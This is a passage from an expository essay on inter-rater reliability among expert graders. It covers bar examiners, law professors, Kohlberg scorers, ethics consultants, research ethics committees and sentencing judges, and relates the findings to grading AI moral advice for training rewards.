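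A rough calculation shows how much of the error in an essay score might come from each source. Suppose the professors' 0.58 also held for bar essays. Then 42% of the variation in single grades would come from graders, 25% would reflect ability that carries over to other questions, and the remaining 33% would reflect how well the examinee happened to do on that question. These figures come from different exams forty years apart, and trained bar graders probably agree more than 0.58, so they serve only to illustrate the reasoning:

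| What the examiner pays for | Reliability as a measure of the examinee |
|---|---|
| One essay, one grader | 0.25 |
| One essay, two graders | 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.33 + 0.21) = 0.32 |
| Two essays, a different grader for each | 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.165 + 0.21) = 0.40 |
| One essay, unlimited graders | 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.33) = 0.43 |

Scoring two essays with one grader each is almost as reliable as scoring one essay with every grader in the country. Brennan's science assessment showed the same pattern, although its graders disagreed far less.

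Klein and Hart did find that grades on the common question correlated at 0.71 with students' course grades, which they took as a sign that students performed consistently on different essays. But the common question was part of the final exam, so doing well on it probably raised a student's course grade.

For an AI developer, the 0.58 is the relevant comparison when the grade is a reward for one answer, while the 0.25 is more relevant when judging a chatbot across many moral problems.

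### Double grading on the new bar exam

NCBE has designed a replacement, the NextGen bar exam, and scheduled its first use for July 2026. It replaces relative grading with a fixed rubric, which two graders use to score each answer independently. If their scores differ by more than a set amount, the answer goes to adjudication, where the graders reach a consensus or a senior grader decides.

NCBE's *NextGen Research Brief* describes a field test in January 2024 in which 11,127 answers had two graders, and 30% of them needed adjudication. A full-length prototype followed in October 2024, and then a beta test in January 2026 with 1,512 examinees and 140 graders. NCBE's *The NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026) gives the share of answers that needed adjudication in each:

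| Task | Prototype | Beta test |
|---|---|---|
| Performance tasks | 5.5% | 22.7% |
| Legal research, short answers | 17.7% | 12.5% |
| Legal research, single-issue writing | 11.8% | 8.4% |
| Counseling sets | 24.5% | 22.1% |
| Drafting sets | 6.8% | 3.2% |

The combined counts give adjudication rates of 20% for the prototype and 19% for the beta test. McWilliams (2025), NCBE's chief product officer, reports higher rates, which fell from 39% in the field test to 25% in the prototype. NCBE's publications agree that adjudication became less common after the field test, but differ on how common it was.

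The counseling sets are the closest of these tasks to moral advice because they ask the examinee to advise a client or help settle a dispute. They had the highest adjudication rate in the prototype and nearly the highest in the beta test. These rates alone don't show that advice is harder to grade than drafting, because an adjudication rate also depends on the tolerance and on how many points an answer can earn. Doubling the tolerance, for example, would lower the rate even if the graders' scores stayed the same.

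NCBE also reports inter-rater agreement of 78% for counseling sets in the beta test, and describes agreement overall as strong. The 78% is the share of answers that did not need adjudication, so it isn't separate evidence. On performance tasks, agreement fell from 95% in the prototype to 77% in the beta test, although NCBE had more experience by then and was using the same basic procedure.

In the beta test, one grader applied criteria that didn't match the rubric, and agreement on the four counseling questions involved was only 47% to 56%. The reviewers noticed because a second person had graded the same answers. If only one person had graded each answer, as a developer short of specialists might prefer, nothing would have distinguished those scores from the rest.

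Teams that met several times to discuss their grading had much lower adjudication rates than those that never met or met only at the end. Discussion probably helped them apply the rubric correctly, but it can also lead a team to adopt a shared habit that the rubric doesn't support. NCBE checks for this with answers that experts have scored in advance. According to McWilliams, graders of the prototype matched these scores 90% of the time on average. To use this check for moral advice, a developer would first have to find experts who agreed on how to score the check answers.

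### Law professors choosing between answers

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) provides new evidence on how far law professors agree. Sixteen professors who teach contracts from the same casebook wrote short answers to 40 questions of the kind students ask in office hours. They then made 2,918 blind comparisons between pairs of answers, some by colleagues and some by two AI systems, choosing the one they would rather give a student. They preferred the AI answer about 75% of the time.

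Salinas and colleagues calculated how often professors chose the same answer when at least two of them had compared the same pair, one answer written by Gemini and the other by a colleague. The professors agreed about 77% of the time on questions of legal policy, 68% on recall of a case or statute, and 65% on both recall of doctrine and hypothetical cases. The researchers compared these rates with the lowest agreement possible given how often the professors preferred the AI answer on each question, and concluded that the professors share a professional standard.

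Agreement is lower after correcting for chance. If two professors each chose the AI answer independently and at random 76% of the time, they would agree on 0.76² + 0.24² = 0.635 of the pairs. Against this baseline, agreement of 0.77 on policy questions corresponds to a kappa of about 0.37, and agreement of 0.65 on hypotheticals to a kappa of less than 0.1. The calculation is rough because the preference for AI answers varied between professors and questions. Still, it suggests that on hypotheticals the professors agreed mainly that the AI answers were better, and much less about which pairs were exceptions.

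The professors agreed most on policy questions, where people with different values might be expected to differ most. They were choosing the answer that would serve a student better, not the right policy, and two people who disagree about a policy can agree that one explanation of it is fairer. Linn, Klein and Hart (1970), in *The Nature and Correlates of Law School Essay Grades*, found something similar when they looked at contracts answers. Those that had earned high grades dealt with the major issues and argued both sides while pushing strongly for one conclusion.

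Graders of moral advice could agree for the same reason if they scored how well an answer is argued rather than what it recommends. The philosopher and the ethicist might both mark Answer B down for spending only one sentence on the promise. But the woman has asked what to do, and graders who ignored the recommendation would also leave the gas out of the score.

Studies that compare an AI grader with a professor usually can't show how far professors agree with each other. *Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2026) found correlations of up to 0.93 between an AI system's grades and the human grader's on law school exams when the system had a detailed rubric. This shows that a machine can follow one grader's rubric closely, but a colleague with a different rubric might have ranked the students differently. Eric Posner, a co-author, said in the University of Chicago Law School's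 *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* that there is no objective grade and that every exam probably has "a distribution of reasonable grades."

Posner may be right, but not every difference between professors is reasonable. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, describes a study in which some professors' grades were much more predictive than others'. The less predictive professors also tended to be worse at predicting their own later grades for the same students. Even if they were measuring different skills, this is hard to explain unless their grades contained more noise.

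### Student essays about ethical decisions

Evidence on essays about ethics is thinner. One source is James Madison University, which teaches students to approach a decision through eight questions about fairness, outcomes, responsibilities, character, liberty, empathy, authority and rights. *Evaluating Copilot as an Essay Rater*, by Liu, Hathcoat and colleagues, used 100 student essays that human raters had scored with a five-criterion rubric based on this framework. A many-facet Rasch analysis found that the human raters differed in severity and that Copilot fell within their range. How closely Copilot matched the human raters depended on the criterion.

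The raters were not equally strict, even though they shared a rubric. Agreement on one criterion is also no reason to expect agreement on the rest. Raters can agree fairly easily on whether a student has mentioned a consideration, but much less easily on whether the student has weighed it well.

The eight questions don't commit the grader to a single moral theory. Answer A, which relies on the promise, would get credit for discussing responsibilities, and Answer B, which has the gas disconnected, would get credit for considering outcomes. The philosopher and the ethicist could probably agree on this, but they would disagree again when scoring how well each answer weighs responsibilities against outcomes.

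### Kohlberg's interview and its scoring manual

The highest agreement comes from a method that does commit its scorers to a theory. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg studied moral development by asking people about dilemmas. In the best known, a man named Heinz can't afford a drug that might save his dying wife, and the interviewer asks whether he should steal it, and why. Kohlberg was interested in the reasons people gave. He thought that people move through a fixed sequence of stages: avoiding punishment, trading favours, meeting the expectations of people close to them, upholding the law and social order, and, in some cases, following principles of rights and justice.

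Early versions of the scoring relied heavily on the scorer's judgment, and in a 1974 review the psychologists William Kurtines and Esther Greif criticised the lack of evidence that it was reliable. Anne Colby, Kohlberg and their colleagues responded with a much stricter method, published in *The Measurement of Moral Judgment* (1987). The scorer first sorts each reason by the issue it supports, which in Heinz's case is either life or law. The scorer then looks for a matching model judgment in a manual of several hundred pages, which assigns each one a stage. The interview's overall score is a weighted average of the stages of the matches.

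With this manual, correlations between trained scorers ranged from 0.92 to 0.98 on the interview's three forms. That is far above the 0.31 for Diederich's readers, but the comparison overstates the manual's advantage. The people interviewed included both children and adults, and it's easier to rank a ten-year-old against a graduate student than to rank two graduate students. A developer comparing several good answers from the same chatbot would see a much narrower range of quality.

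A more serious objection is that the scorers agree because they are all applying the moral view built into the manual. Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg, made the best-known version of this argument in *In a Different Voice* (1982). Kohlberg had based his stages on interviews with boys and men. Gilligan argued that he treated justice and rights as the mature way to think about morality, and so undervalued an approach based on care and keeping relationships intact.

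Gilligan's main example is how two eleven-year-olds, Jake and Amy, respond to the Heinz dilemma. Jake says Heinz should steal the drug because a life is worth more than money. Amy doesn't want Heinz to steal it, but she doesn't want his wife to die either. She worries about what will happen to the wife if Heinz goes to prison, and suggests they talk to the druggist or find another way to get the money. On Kohlberg's scale, Amy scores about a full stage lower than Jake. Two scorers using the manual might agree completely on these scores, but their agreement would not show whether Amy's reasoning is worse.

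Kohlberg's side had several replies. Lawrence Walker reviewed the research in 1984 and found that most studies showed no difference between male and female scores, and that the exceptions often compared men and women with different levels of education or different jobs. In a meta-analysis published in 2000, Sara Jaffee and Janet Hyde found that women used care reasoning slightly more (by 0.28 standard deviations) and men used justice reasoning slightly more (by 0.19).

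I think these findings count heavily against the claim that the interview is biased against women.

They do not refute the objection about care. A manual that undervalues care would do so for both men and women, so their average scores could still be equal.

Another reply is that scores rise regularly with age in the order of the stages, which would be hard to explain if the manual measured only the scorers' training. Colby, Kohlberg and two colleagues reported in 1983 on 58 boys whom they had interviewed every three or four years for about two decades. Nearly all of them moved up through the stages without skipping any. But Kohlberg's group had revised the scoring over the years, partly because earlier versions produced results that didn't fit the theory, so the scoring and the theory are not fully independent. A regular sequence also would not show that the later stages are morally better.

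In a 1983 response to critics, Kohlberg, Charles Levine and Alexandra Hewer described the theory as an account of reasoning about justice, and accepted that morality includes more than that. This is a reasonable defence of the interview, but it narrows what the scores mean. The same would apply to a rubric for AI answers. Experts who follow a manual that ranks promises above safety will give Answer A the higher score almost every time. The developer will find excellent agreement because whoever wrote the manual had already decided which matters more.

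### Ethics examinations with simulated patients

Medical schools sometimes test ethics with an objective structured clinical examination, in which students move between stations and an examiner at each one scores how they deal with an actor playing a patient or relative. A student might have to respond to a patient who refuses treatment, and then to a family that wants the doctor to hide a diagnosis.

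Peter Singer, a bioethicist in Toronto who is not the philosopher of the same name, tested this format with colleagues in the 1990s. The main difficulty was that a student's performance on one case only weakly predicted performance on another, so a reliable score would require many more ethics stations than a school could normally run. Researchers in medical education call this case specificity and have also found it in diagnosis. As with the tasks in Brennan's science assessment, the way to make scores more reliable is to add cases rather than improve the examiners.

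### Comparing the figures

The values in the table below can't all be compared directly. A correlation ignores differences in how harshly graders mark, and agreement within a tolerance depends on how wide the tolerance is. Agreement about which answer is better looks high when one kind of answer usually wins. The two bar exam reliabilities measure how consistent scores are across questions, so they would be well below 1 even if graders never disagreed. Only the figures for the student papers, the contracts answers and Kohlberg's interview are broadly comparable, though the people in Kohlberg's interviews differed far more in age.

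| Task | Graders | Guidance | Statistic | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year college papers (Diederich and colleagues) | 53 readers from six fields | No rubric | Median correlation between two readers | 0.31 |
| Contracts exam answers (Klein and Hart) | 16 law professors | Shared five-point scale | Intraclass correlation, one grader | 0.58 |
| One NCBE bar essay (Case) | State bar graders | Grading materials and optional workshop | Reliability across questions, estimated from six essays | 0.25 |
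| Written part of the bar exam, February 2016 (Albanese) | Graders in 17 jurisdictions | Grading materials and optional workshop | Reliability across eight tasks | 0.72 on average |
| NextGen counseling sets, beta test (NCBE) | Two graders per answer | Rubric, calibration and monitoring | Scores within tolerance | 78% |
| Short answers on contract law (Salinas and colleagues) | 16 law professors | No rubric | Same answer preferred | 0.65 to 0.77 |
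| Ethical-reasoning essays (Liu and colleagues) | Human raters | Five-criterion rubric | Rasch severity | Raters differed |
| Kohlberg's Moral Judgment Interview | Trained scorers | Manual of several hundred pages | Correlation between scorers | 0.92 to 0.98 |
| Clinical ethics examination | Examiners at each station | Set scoring for each case | Consistency across cases | Low |

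## How far professionals agree on ethics consultations, research ethics reviews and sentences

Most of the graders discussed so far marked students' work. Hospital ethicists, research ethics committees and judges make decisions about real patients, research volunteers and defendants. Researchers have given many of them the same material to see how far they agree.

### Scoring an ethics consultation

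Most hospitals in the United States offer ethics consultation, in which staff or a patient's family ask for help with a decision such as whether to stop treatment. The consultant reads the medical record, talks to the people involved and often mediates between them, then writes a record of the case, usually with a recommendation. The Hastings Center's *Improving the Quality of Clinical Ethics Consultants* (2013) says that consultants need training so that they don't impose their own values.

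*Ethics Consultation Quality Assessment Tool* (Pearlman, Foglia and colleagues, 2016) describes the ECQAT, a tool for grading written records of ethics consultations. The rater considers how well the record presents the ethics question, the information the case requires, the analysis of the ethical issues, and the conclusion or recommendation. The rater then gives the whole record a single score from 1 (poor) to 4 (strong). Scores of 3 and 4 count as acceptable.

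A rater may assign a high level even if they would have made a different recommendation. But a rater who dislikes a recommendation may also judge the reasoning behind it more harshly. Such a halo effect would be impossible to detect from a single overall level.

*Training to Increase Rater Reliability When Assessing the Quality of Ethics Consultation* (Pearlman, Alfandre and colleagues, 2018) tested whether ethics consultants could learn to use the ECQAT consistently. The study recruited 28 consultants for a six-session online course. At each session, they and their teachers rated and discussed one or two records, and the researchers compared the consultants' ratings with ratings experts had already set. Accuracy improved with practice, but only a minority of the consultants reached the target of matching the experts at least 80% of the time.

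That target was an imprecise test because the course covered at most 12 records. On ten records, a trainee with a true accuracy of 80% would reach the target about two times in three, and one with a true accuracy of 70% would reach it more than one time in three. The result is still discouraging, because the trainees were practising consultants who had just spent six sessions discussing the standard.

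The trainees rated strong and poor records more accurately than those in between. This is partly expected on any four-level scale, because a rater can score a level 2 record too high or too low, but can only score a level 4 record too low. The difference matters for AI training because once a chatbot rarely gives terrible advice, most of its answers will fall in the middle of the scale, where these trainees had the most trouble.

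### The portfolio pilot and two uncertain figures

Relias Media's *Is individual qualified to perform clinical ethics consults?* describes a two-step plan by the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH) to assess individual consultants. Consultants would first submit a portfolio that included their education and discussions of cases, and reviewers would use it to decide who could take an oral examination.

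In *A Pilot Evaluation of Portfolios for Quality Attestation of Clinical Ethics Consultants*, Fins, Kodish and colleagues report on 23 portfolios. The scores varied reasonably widely, which is necessary for an assessment to tell candidates apart. But scores can also vary because some candidates had harsher reviewers, so the variation alone isn't evidence of reliability.

In *Finding the Right Tools for Assessing Quality of Clinical Ethics Consultation*, an editorial about both projects, Magnus reports an inter-rater reliability of 43% on a four-point scale and 74% for pass or fail. From the wording, these figures seem to be for the ECQAT, although the same passage then questions the pass mark in the portfolio pilot. Magnus doesn't name the statistic either.

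The editorial doesn't make clear whether the figures are percent agreement or kappas, though percent agreement seems likelier. If they are percent agreement and the raters used every level equally often, chance agreement would be 25% on four levels and 50% on two. Kappa would then be 0.24 for the four levels and 0.48 for pass or fail. If 80% of the records had passed, kappa for the 74% agreement on pass or fail would be only 0.19. If the figures are themselves kappas, the raters agreed much more closely than these calculations suggest.

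Magnus also thinks it was perhaps a mistake to tell portfolio candidates so early whether they had passed. The oral examination was a chance to check whether the portfolio scores were valid, but that required people with low scores to take it too, and few people who have just failed the first step are likely to volunteer for the second.

### Why coarser scales raise agreement

Raters who agree on 43% of records with four levels can agree on 74% with two, without judging any better. Suppose two raters grade 100 consultation records as follows:

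| | Second rater: 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First rater: 1** | 13 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| **2** | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| **3** | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| **4** | 0 | 3 | 7 | 14 |

The two raters give the same level to 43 of the 100 records. If levels 1 and 2 count as a fail and levels 3 and 4 as a pass, agreement rises to 74%, even though no ratings have changed. This is because in 31 of the 57 disagreements, both raters chose a failing level or both chose a passing one.

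| Statistic | Four levels | Pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 43% | 74% |
| Kappa | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.64 | 0.48 |

Merging the four levels into pass and fail doubles ordinary kappa but lowers weighted kappa. Weighted kappa gives little weight to a disagreement between a 3 and a 4, and most disagreements on the four-level scale were this small. After the merger, a 2 from one rater and a 3 from the other count as a complete disagreement. The merger also discards the raters' partial agreement about which passing records were strongest.

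If weighted kappa is treated as the reliability of one rater, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the number of raters needed to reach a reliability of 0.80. It would take three on the four-level scale and five on pass or fail. A developer who switches to a coarser scale may therefore need more graders.

Using fewer categories also raises agreement in real ratings. In *Vocal cord movement*, six medical consultants made 1,080 assessments of vocal cords on video. On average, they agreed with one another 67.7% of the time on a five-category scale. When the researchers merged the ratings into three categories, agreement rose to 91.4%.

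A coarse scale makes sense when the decision has only a few options, such as whether to block an unsafe answer. It works less well for a training reward, because two passing answers get the same reward and training doesn't favor the better one.

Another way to raise agreement is to ask narrower questions. The Assessing Clinical Ethics Skills (ACES) tool, which Katherine Wasson and colleagues developed at Loyola University Chicago, lists specific behaviours that a consultant should show in a simulated case, such as explaining the purpose of a meeting. An observer can check these on video, whereas an ECQAT rater has to judge how good an analysis is. The ACES tool also covers how a consultant treats people in the room, which a written record may not show. But a consultant could do everything on a checklist like this and still give bad advice.

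Professionals don't always welcome a common standard. In *The clinical ethics credentialing project* (2010), practising consultants met every month to apply a standard instrument to their own consultation notes, and the process drew "resistance and disagreement".

### Committees that reviewed the same study

Graders can also agree that an analysis is good but disagree about what to do. In 1993, Ellen Fox and Carol Stocking reported that ethics consultants gave different recommendations about life-prolonging treatment for the same hypothetical patients in a persistent vegetative state. Research ethics committees provide more detailed evidence, because they record their decisions and their reasons.

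For *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* (2016), Gale, Hyde and Modi sent the same application to 12 UK committees, whose members didn't know that other committees had it too. The trial would compare continuing milk feeds with stopping them for a while, both common practices for premature babies who need a blood transfusion. Parents would receive a two-page information sheet, and their baby would take part unless they opted out.

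None of the committees objected to the use of electronic patient records, and the one that objected to the short information sheet later accepted it. But nine raised concerns about opt-out consent. Three of the twelve committees rejected the trial because they considered this form of consent invalid, and the other nine approved it. All of them had the same protocol and standardised replies from the researchers, so the split was about whether opt-out consent is acceptable.

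Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, compared the minutes of those meetings with minutes from two exercises run by the Health Research Authority, which oversees the committees in England. They sorted the comments into themes and called a theme a "top theme" if more than half of the committees had raised it. A committee's consistency score is the share of its themes that were top themes. A committee that raised 35 themes, five of them top themes, would score 5/35, or 0.14.

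The table gives the average score in each exercise. It also gives the probability that two committees picked at random reached the same opinion, calculated from the number of committees on each side.

| Study under review | Committees | Opinions | Two committees agree | Average consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk feeds during transfusion | 12 | 9 favourable, 3 unfavourable | 59% | 0.32 |
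| Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections | 15 | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 49% | 0.23 |
| Sleep boxes for newborn babies | 20 | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 61% | 0.35 |

A provisional opinion means that the committee wants changes or more information before it decides. The committees in the second and third exercises couldn't question the researchers, and they knew that others were reviewing the same study. Trace and Kolstoe think the committees might have reached different opinions if they had talked to the researchers. In the trial with premature babies, such exchanges led most of the committees that had doubts at first to approve the trial.

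The consistency scores are harder to interpret because they count remarks about typing errors as well as remarks about safety, and because a committee's score falls if it notices a serious problem that the others missed. Still, only one committee in the three exercises scored above 0.5. For each of the others, at least half of the themes in its minutes were ones that most committees reviewing the same study had not raised.

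According to Trace and Kolstoe, earlier studies had found research ethics committees fairly consistent in their final opinions but inconsistent in their reasons. Similarly, two experts could both give an AI model's answer a 4 but write quite different rubrics to explain the score.

### The 208 judges and 16 cases

The three committees that rejected opt-out consent might be strict about everything, or they might object to opt-out consent in particular. The same people would have to judge several cases to show which is true.

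In *Sentence Decisionmaking* (1981), Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues gave US federal judges 16 hypothetical cases of bank robbery or fraud. Each case had seven facts, including the offender's age, criminal record and role in the crime, and the judges chose any combination of prison, supervision and a fine. At the time, American judges could adopt their own theory of punishment and apply it within very wide legal limits (*Questioning Blackmun's Thesis*). The main analysis covers 208 judges.

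In the essay *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein report that the prison terms two randomly chosen judges set for the same case differed by more than 3.5 years on average, when the average term was seven years. They call this unwanted variation "noise", as opposed to bias, which pushes judgments in one direction.

Clancy and colleagues divided the variation in prison terms as follows:

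| Source | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Differences between the cases | 45% |
| Differences between judges in overall severity | 21% |
| Interactions, mostly between judges and features of the case | 34% |

The mean squares imply that the first row already contains every difference between the 16 average sentences. If so, the 34% in the last row consists only of judge-by-case disagreement and any passing variation in a judge's decisions. The paper, however, describes the last row as also including interactions among the facts of a case, such as a guilty plea helping an accomplice more than a ringleader.

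On that reading, about three-fifths of the disagreement between judges was about particular cases and two-fifths was about general severity. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call these pattern noise and level noise. They write that pattern noise is usually larger, but in their book *Noise* (2021) they treat the two as roughly equal in this study. That matches the figures if pattern noise includes only the 22.8% of variation that Clancy and colleagues traced to judges' reactions to specific facts. The other 11% might come from judges' reactions to combinations of facts, or from decisions they wouldn't have repeated the next day. Each judge sentenced each case only once, so the study can't separate these two sources.

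The largest traceable disagreement was over the type of crime, and it accounted for 11.7% of all variation. Some judges thought bank robbery much worse than fraud, and others saw less difference. Disagreement over the offender's record accounted for another 4.8%. A 1974 study of judges in one federal circuit had found a similar pattern. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, a few judges in that study were consistently severe or lenient, but differences over particular crimes were more important. Some judges were fairly lenient with drug traffickers and harsh with white-collar offenders, and others were the opposite.

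Taken at face value, the mean squares also give a dependability coefficient of 0.46 for one judge's prison terms, and reaching 0.80 would require averaging the terms set by five judges. Removing all differences in severity between judges would raise the coefficient for one judge only to 0.56, close to the 0.58 for law professors grading contracts answers. These figures may overstate the judges' reliability, because the researchers chose extreme facts, such as no arrests or twelve.

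Some of the disagreement came from the judges' different aims. After sentencing, each judge chose the main goal of the sentence in four of the cases from deterring others, deterring the offender, rehabilitation, retribution and incapacitation (keeping the offender from committing more crimes). In 12 of the 16 cases, no goal had majority support. Judges tended to give longer terms when they wanted to incapacitate an offender and shorter ones when they wanted to rehabilitate. Clancy and colleagues admit that the judges may have picked a goal to fit a sentence they had already chosen.

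Judges also disagreed about how severe the punishments were. When the researchers combined prison, supervision and fines into one measure of perceived severity, 39% of the variation came from judges' views of how harsh a given sentence is, and only 14% came from the facts of the case. Two judges could therefore agree on how serious a crime was and still give different sentences because three years in prison seemed harsher to one of them.

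AI researchers have since started using the terms "level noise" and "pattern noise", but pattern noise can be tricky to calculate. In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) point out that one formula gives pattern noise of 0.49 in an example where everyone agrees, because it counts real differences between the questions as noise. Their replacement measures how much disagreement varies from question to question, so it would be zero if annotators split evenly on every question. The judge-by-case component in generalizability theory avoids both problems.

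### Whether hypothetical cases exaggerate the disagreement

Kahneman and Sibony argue that judges must disagree more in real courtrooms than they did in the 1981 study, because real cases are more complicated. But judges may take more care over a real defendant than over a card with seven facts, and they have more information. The Cambridge Institute of Criminology quotes Andrzej Uhl, a criminologist there, who calls judges' answers to hypothetical cases "cheap talk" and doubts that busy judges pay such cases much attention.

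*Noise in judicial decision-making* (Uhl and Pickett, 2025) used a better test, an exam for aspiring judges in Poland. The 232 candidates had six and a half hours to read a court file of more than 100 pages, sentence the offender and justify the sentence, and their careers depended on the result. Most (54%) chose a suspended prison sentence, while 30% chose community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. Two randomly chosen candidates would pick the same type of punishment only about 39% of the time. Prison terms ranged from a few months to several years.

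These candidates were early in their careers, so experienced judges might agree more. But inattention probably doesn't explain the spread. Judges on real panels also disagree about the same facts, as in the more than 2,900 multi-judge cases that BI Norwegian Business School (2026) describes from courts in five settings, including the US Supreme Court.

### Should committees agree?

Some variation between decision-makers is reasonable. TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* notes that differences between judges don't by themselves amount to unwarranted disparity, because a just sentence depends on the whole situation and no set of rules can replace individual judgment. This is a good reason to give different sentences in different situations, but a much weaker defence of the Polish results, where everyone had the same file.

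Trace and Kolstoe make a different case for tolerating variation. They expect some inconsistency in any process that relies on ethical discussion, especially when research raises new problems. They argue that committees can't avoid broader ethical questions when they review new kinds of research, though others think these questions may be too hard for committees and would limit them to applying existing codes consistently. But Trace and Kolstoe also worry that inconsistent reviews may lead to participants being treated unequally.

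Whether variation is legitimate depends on what the committees disagree about. In the herbal medicine exercise, they disagreed about what "storage" means in the UK's Human Tissue Act. That is a legal question, and at least some of them were probably wrong. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* mentions several studies in which committees applied the same guidelines differently. *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* describes a small American study in which committee members did not know what they were supposed to assess. Better instructions would help in these cases without requiring anyone to give up a moral view.

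Informed people can disagree about whether opt-out consent respects parents enough, but their disagreement means that a trial's approval can depend on which committee reviews it. A UK trial at several hospitals needs approval from only one committee, so if these 12 committees are typical, a trial like this one has about a one in four chance of rejection. Gale and colleagues asked for guidance on opt-out consent for this reason. Guidance would make decisions more consistent, but it could also lead every committee to adopt the same mistaken view, leaving researchers with no dissenting decisions to cite.

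An AI developer can avoid part of this dilemma because a training reward can take any value, while a committee must approve or reject a trial. If nine of 12 experts accept an answer, the developer can record 0.75 instead of a pass. That figure doesn't show whether the three who objected were right, so their reasons are worth keeping too.

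## Whether the same expert gives the same grade twice

A developer who records 0.75 because nine of 12 experts accepted an answer is assuming that each expert would vote the same way next week. Some might not, so part of the apparent disagreement between experts may come from individual experts grading inconsistently.

Suppose the ethicist who gave Answer B a 4 grades it again a month later and gives it a 3. The change could be random, or it could be rater drift, if the ethicist has become stricter with every answer. Or the ethicist may have just read an excellent answer to another dilemma, which made B look worse. Random changes mostly cancel out over many answers, but drift doesn't, because it lowers every grade given that month. The influence of the previous answer cancels out only if answers arrive in random order.

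### How to detect each kind of inconsistency

The most direct check is to mix previously graded answers in with new ones without telling the grader. Suppose an ethicist regrades 100 answers after a month. The second scores are 0.3 points lower on average, which means the ethicist has become about that much stricter. The differences between first and second scores have a standard deviation of 0.6. Each difference contains the random error of two gradings, so the random error in one grading is 0.6/√2, or about 0.42 points. The time between gradings has to be long enough for the ethicist to forget the answers, because a grader who remembers the old scores will look more consistent than they are.

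Graders who match their own earlier scores may still disagree with other graders. In Kishore's simulated example, two graders' scores correlate at 0.69. If half of the variation they don't share were stable personal taste, which a grader repeats when regrading, one grader's first and second scores would correlate at (0.871 + 0.196) / 1.262 = 0.85.

Benchmark answers, like the pre-scored ones NCBE uses to check its graders, can also be used to detect drift. Wolfe, Myford and colleagues (2007), in *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT*, used them on the Advanced Placement (AP) English Literature exam, which American high school students take for college credit. Each AP essay gets only one rating, so the ordinary scores can't be used to tell whether a reader's grading has changed. The researchers gave readers copies of the benchmark essays during the scoring and recorded when each reader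 started and finished each packet. They looked for changes in severity, accuracy and use of the scale, because a reader's average can stay the same while the scores become less accurate or bunch in the middle.

A developer can measure drift by comparing a grader's early and late scores for the same benchmark answer, even if experts disagree about what score it deserves. But benchmark answers take up paid grading time.

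In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) use the standard many-facet Rasch model for tests of how well people work with AI, but warn that a grader's severity can drift and needs monitoring. Researchers can add time to the model by giving each grader a separate severity for each period, which changes the severity term from α(j) to α(j,t).

This model can miss a change that all the graders share. If every grader becomes stricter in March, the scores look the same as if the March answers were worse. To tell the difference, the developer needs to have some of the same answers graded in both periods or assign answers to periods at random.

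Some changes in how an individual grader scores over time are also hard to detect. Wolfe, Moulder and Myford, in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, tested Rasch methods on simulated data. The methods were useful for finding graders who had begun to avoid or favor the ends of the scale, at least when the change was moderate or large. The methods were more likely than not to detect the effects of practice or fatigue only when those effects were very large.

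A developer can test whether the previous answer affects a grade by putting the answers in random order. Neighbouring answers are then unrelated in quality, so any correlation between each score and the one before it must come from the grader. Slow drift in the grader's scoring also makes neighbouring scores alike, so the analyst has to correct for it first. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (Attali, 2011) found that professional essay raters' scores moved towards the score they had just given, and that the effect was smaller when more time passed between the two ratings.

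### Drift in large-scale essay scoring

Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated raters' severity in five successive periods as they scored an essay from California's Golden State Examination. The raters drifted towards the mean, so harsh raters became more lenient and lenient ones harsher. Some drift like this can appear even when raters haven't changed, because those who look extreme at first may have had an unusual batch of essays. If the drift is real, a developer who measures severity in the first week and applies the same correction throughout will overcorrect the later scores.

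Congdon and McQueen (2000), in *The Stability of Rater Severity in Large-Scale Assessment Programs*, studied 16 raters who scored writing by 8,285 elementary school students over seven rating days and rescored the first day's work at the end. The raters differed significantly from one another in severity on every day, and ten of the 16 were significantly more severe or more lenient on the last day than on the first. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, analyzed scores from the 2002 AP English Literature exam and found that some raters' accuracy changed significantly as scoring went on, while others changed how they used the scale.

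Individual markers can become more or less severe over time even when the group as a whole does not. In England's 2008 writing test for 14-year-olds, markers scored some scripts that already had a "true" mark from an expert panel. *Changes in the severity of marking*, a report by University of Bristol researchers for the National Assessment Agency, used the difference between the two marks to look for drift in severity. *Rater effects on essay scoring* (Leckie and Baird, 2011) analysed data from the same test and found no significant drift across the markers as a whole, but individual markers' severity was unstable over time. Experience made no significant difference to severity.

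Drift can be common among raters but have little effect on students' results. Palermo, Bunch and Ridge (2019), in *Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, followed scoring across several rounds of a testing programme. Mathematics scoring was fairly stable, while essay scoring became slightly more severe on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The testing company, Measurement Inc., reports in its own summary of the study, *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, that the cumulative effect on a student's scaled score was less than one point. The scales are 432 to 582 points wide, so the effect is under a quarter of 1% of the range.

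In programmes like these, drift is usually a smaller problem than the differences between graders. A developer with only a few experts can't count on that, because fewer individual changes cancel out. Suppose each grader's severity typically shifts by 0.3 points, in a random direction. If the graders share the work equally, the average score typically shifts by 0.3/√100, or 0.03 points, with 100 graders and by 0.17 points with three. Both figures assume that the graders drift independently, which is unlikely if they discuss their grading or if a better chatbot gradually raises everyone's expectations.

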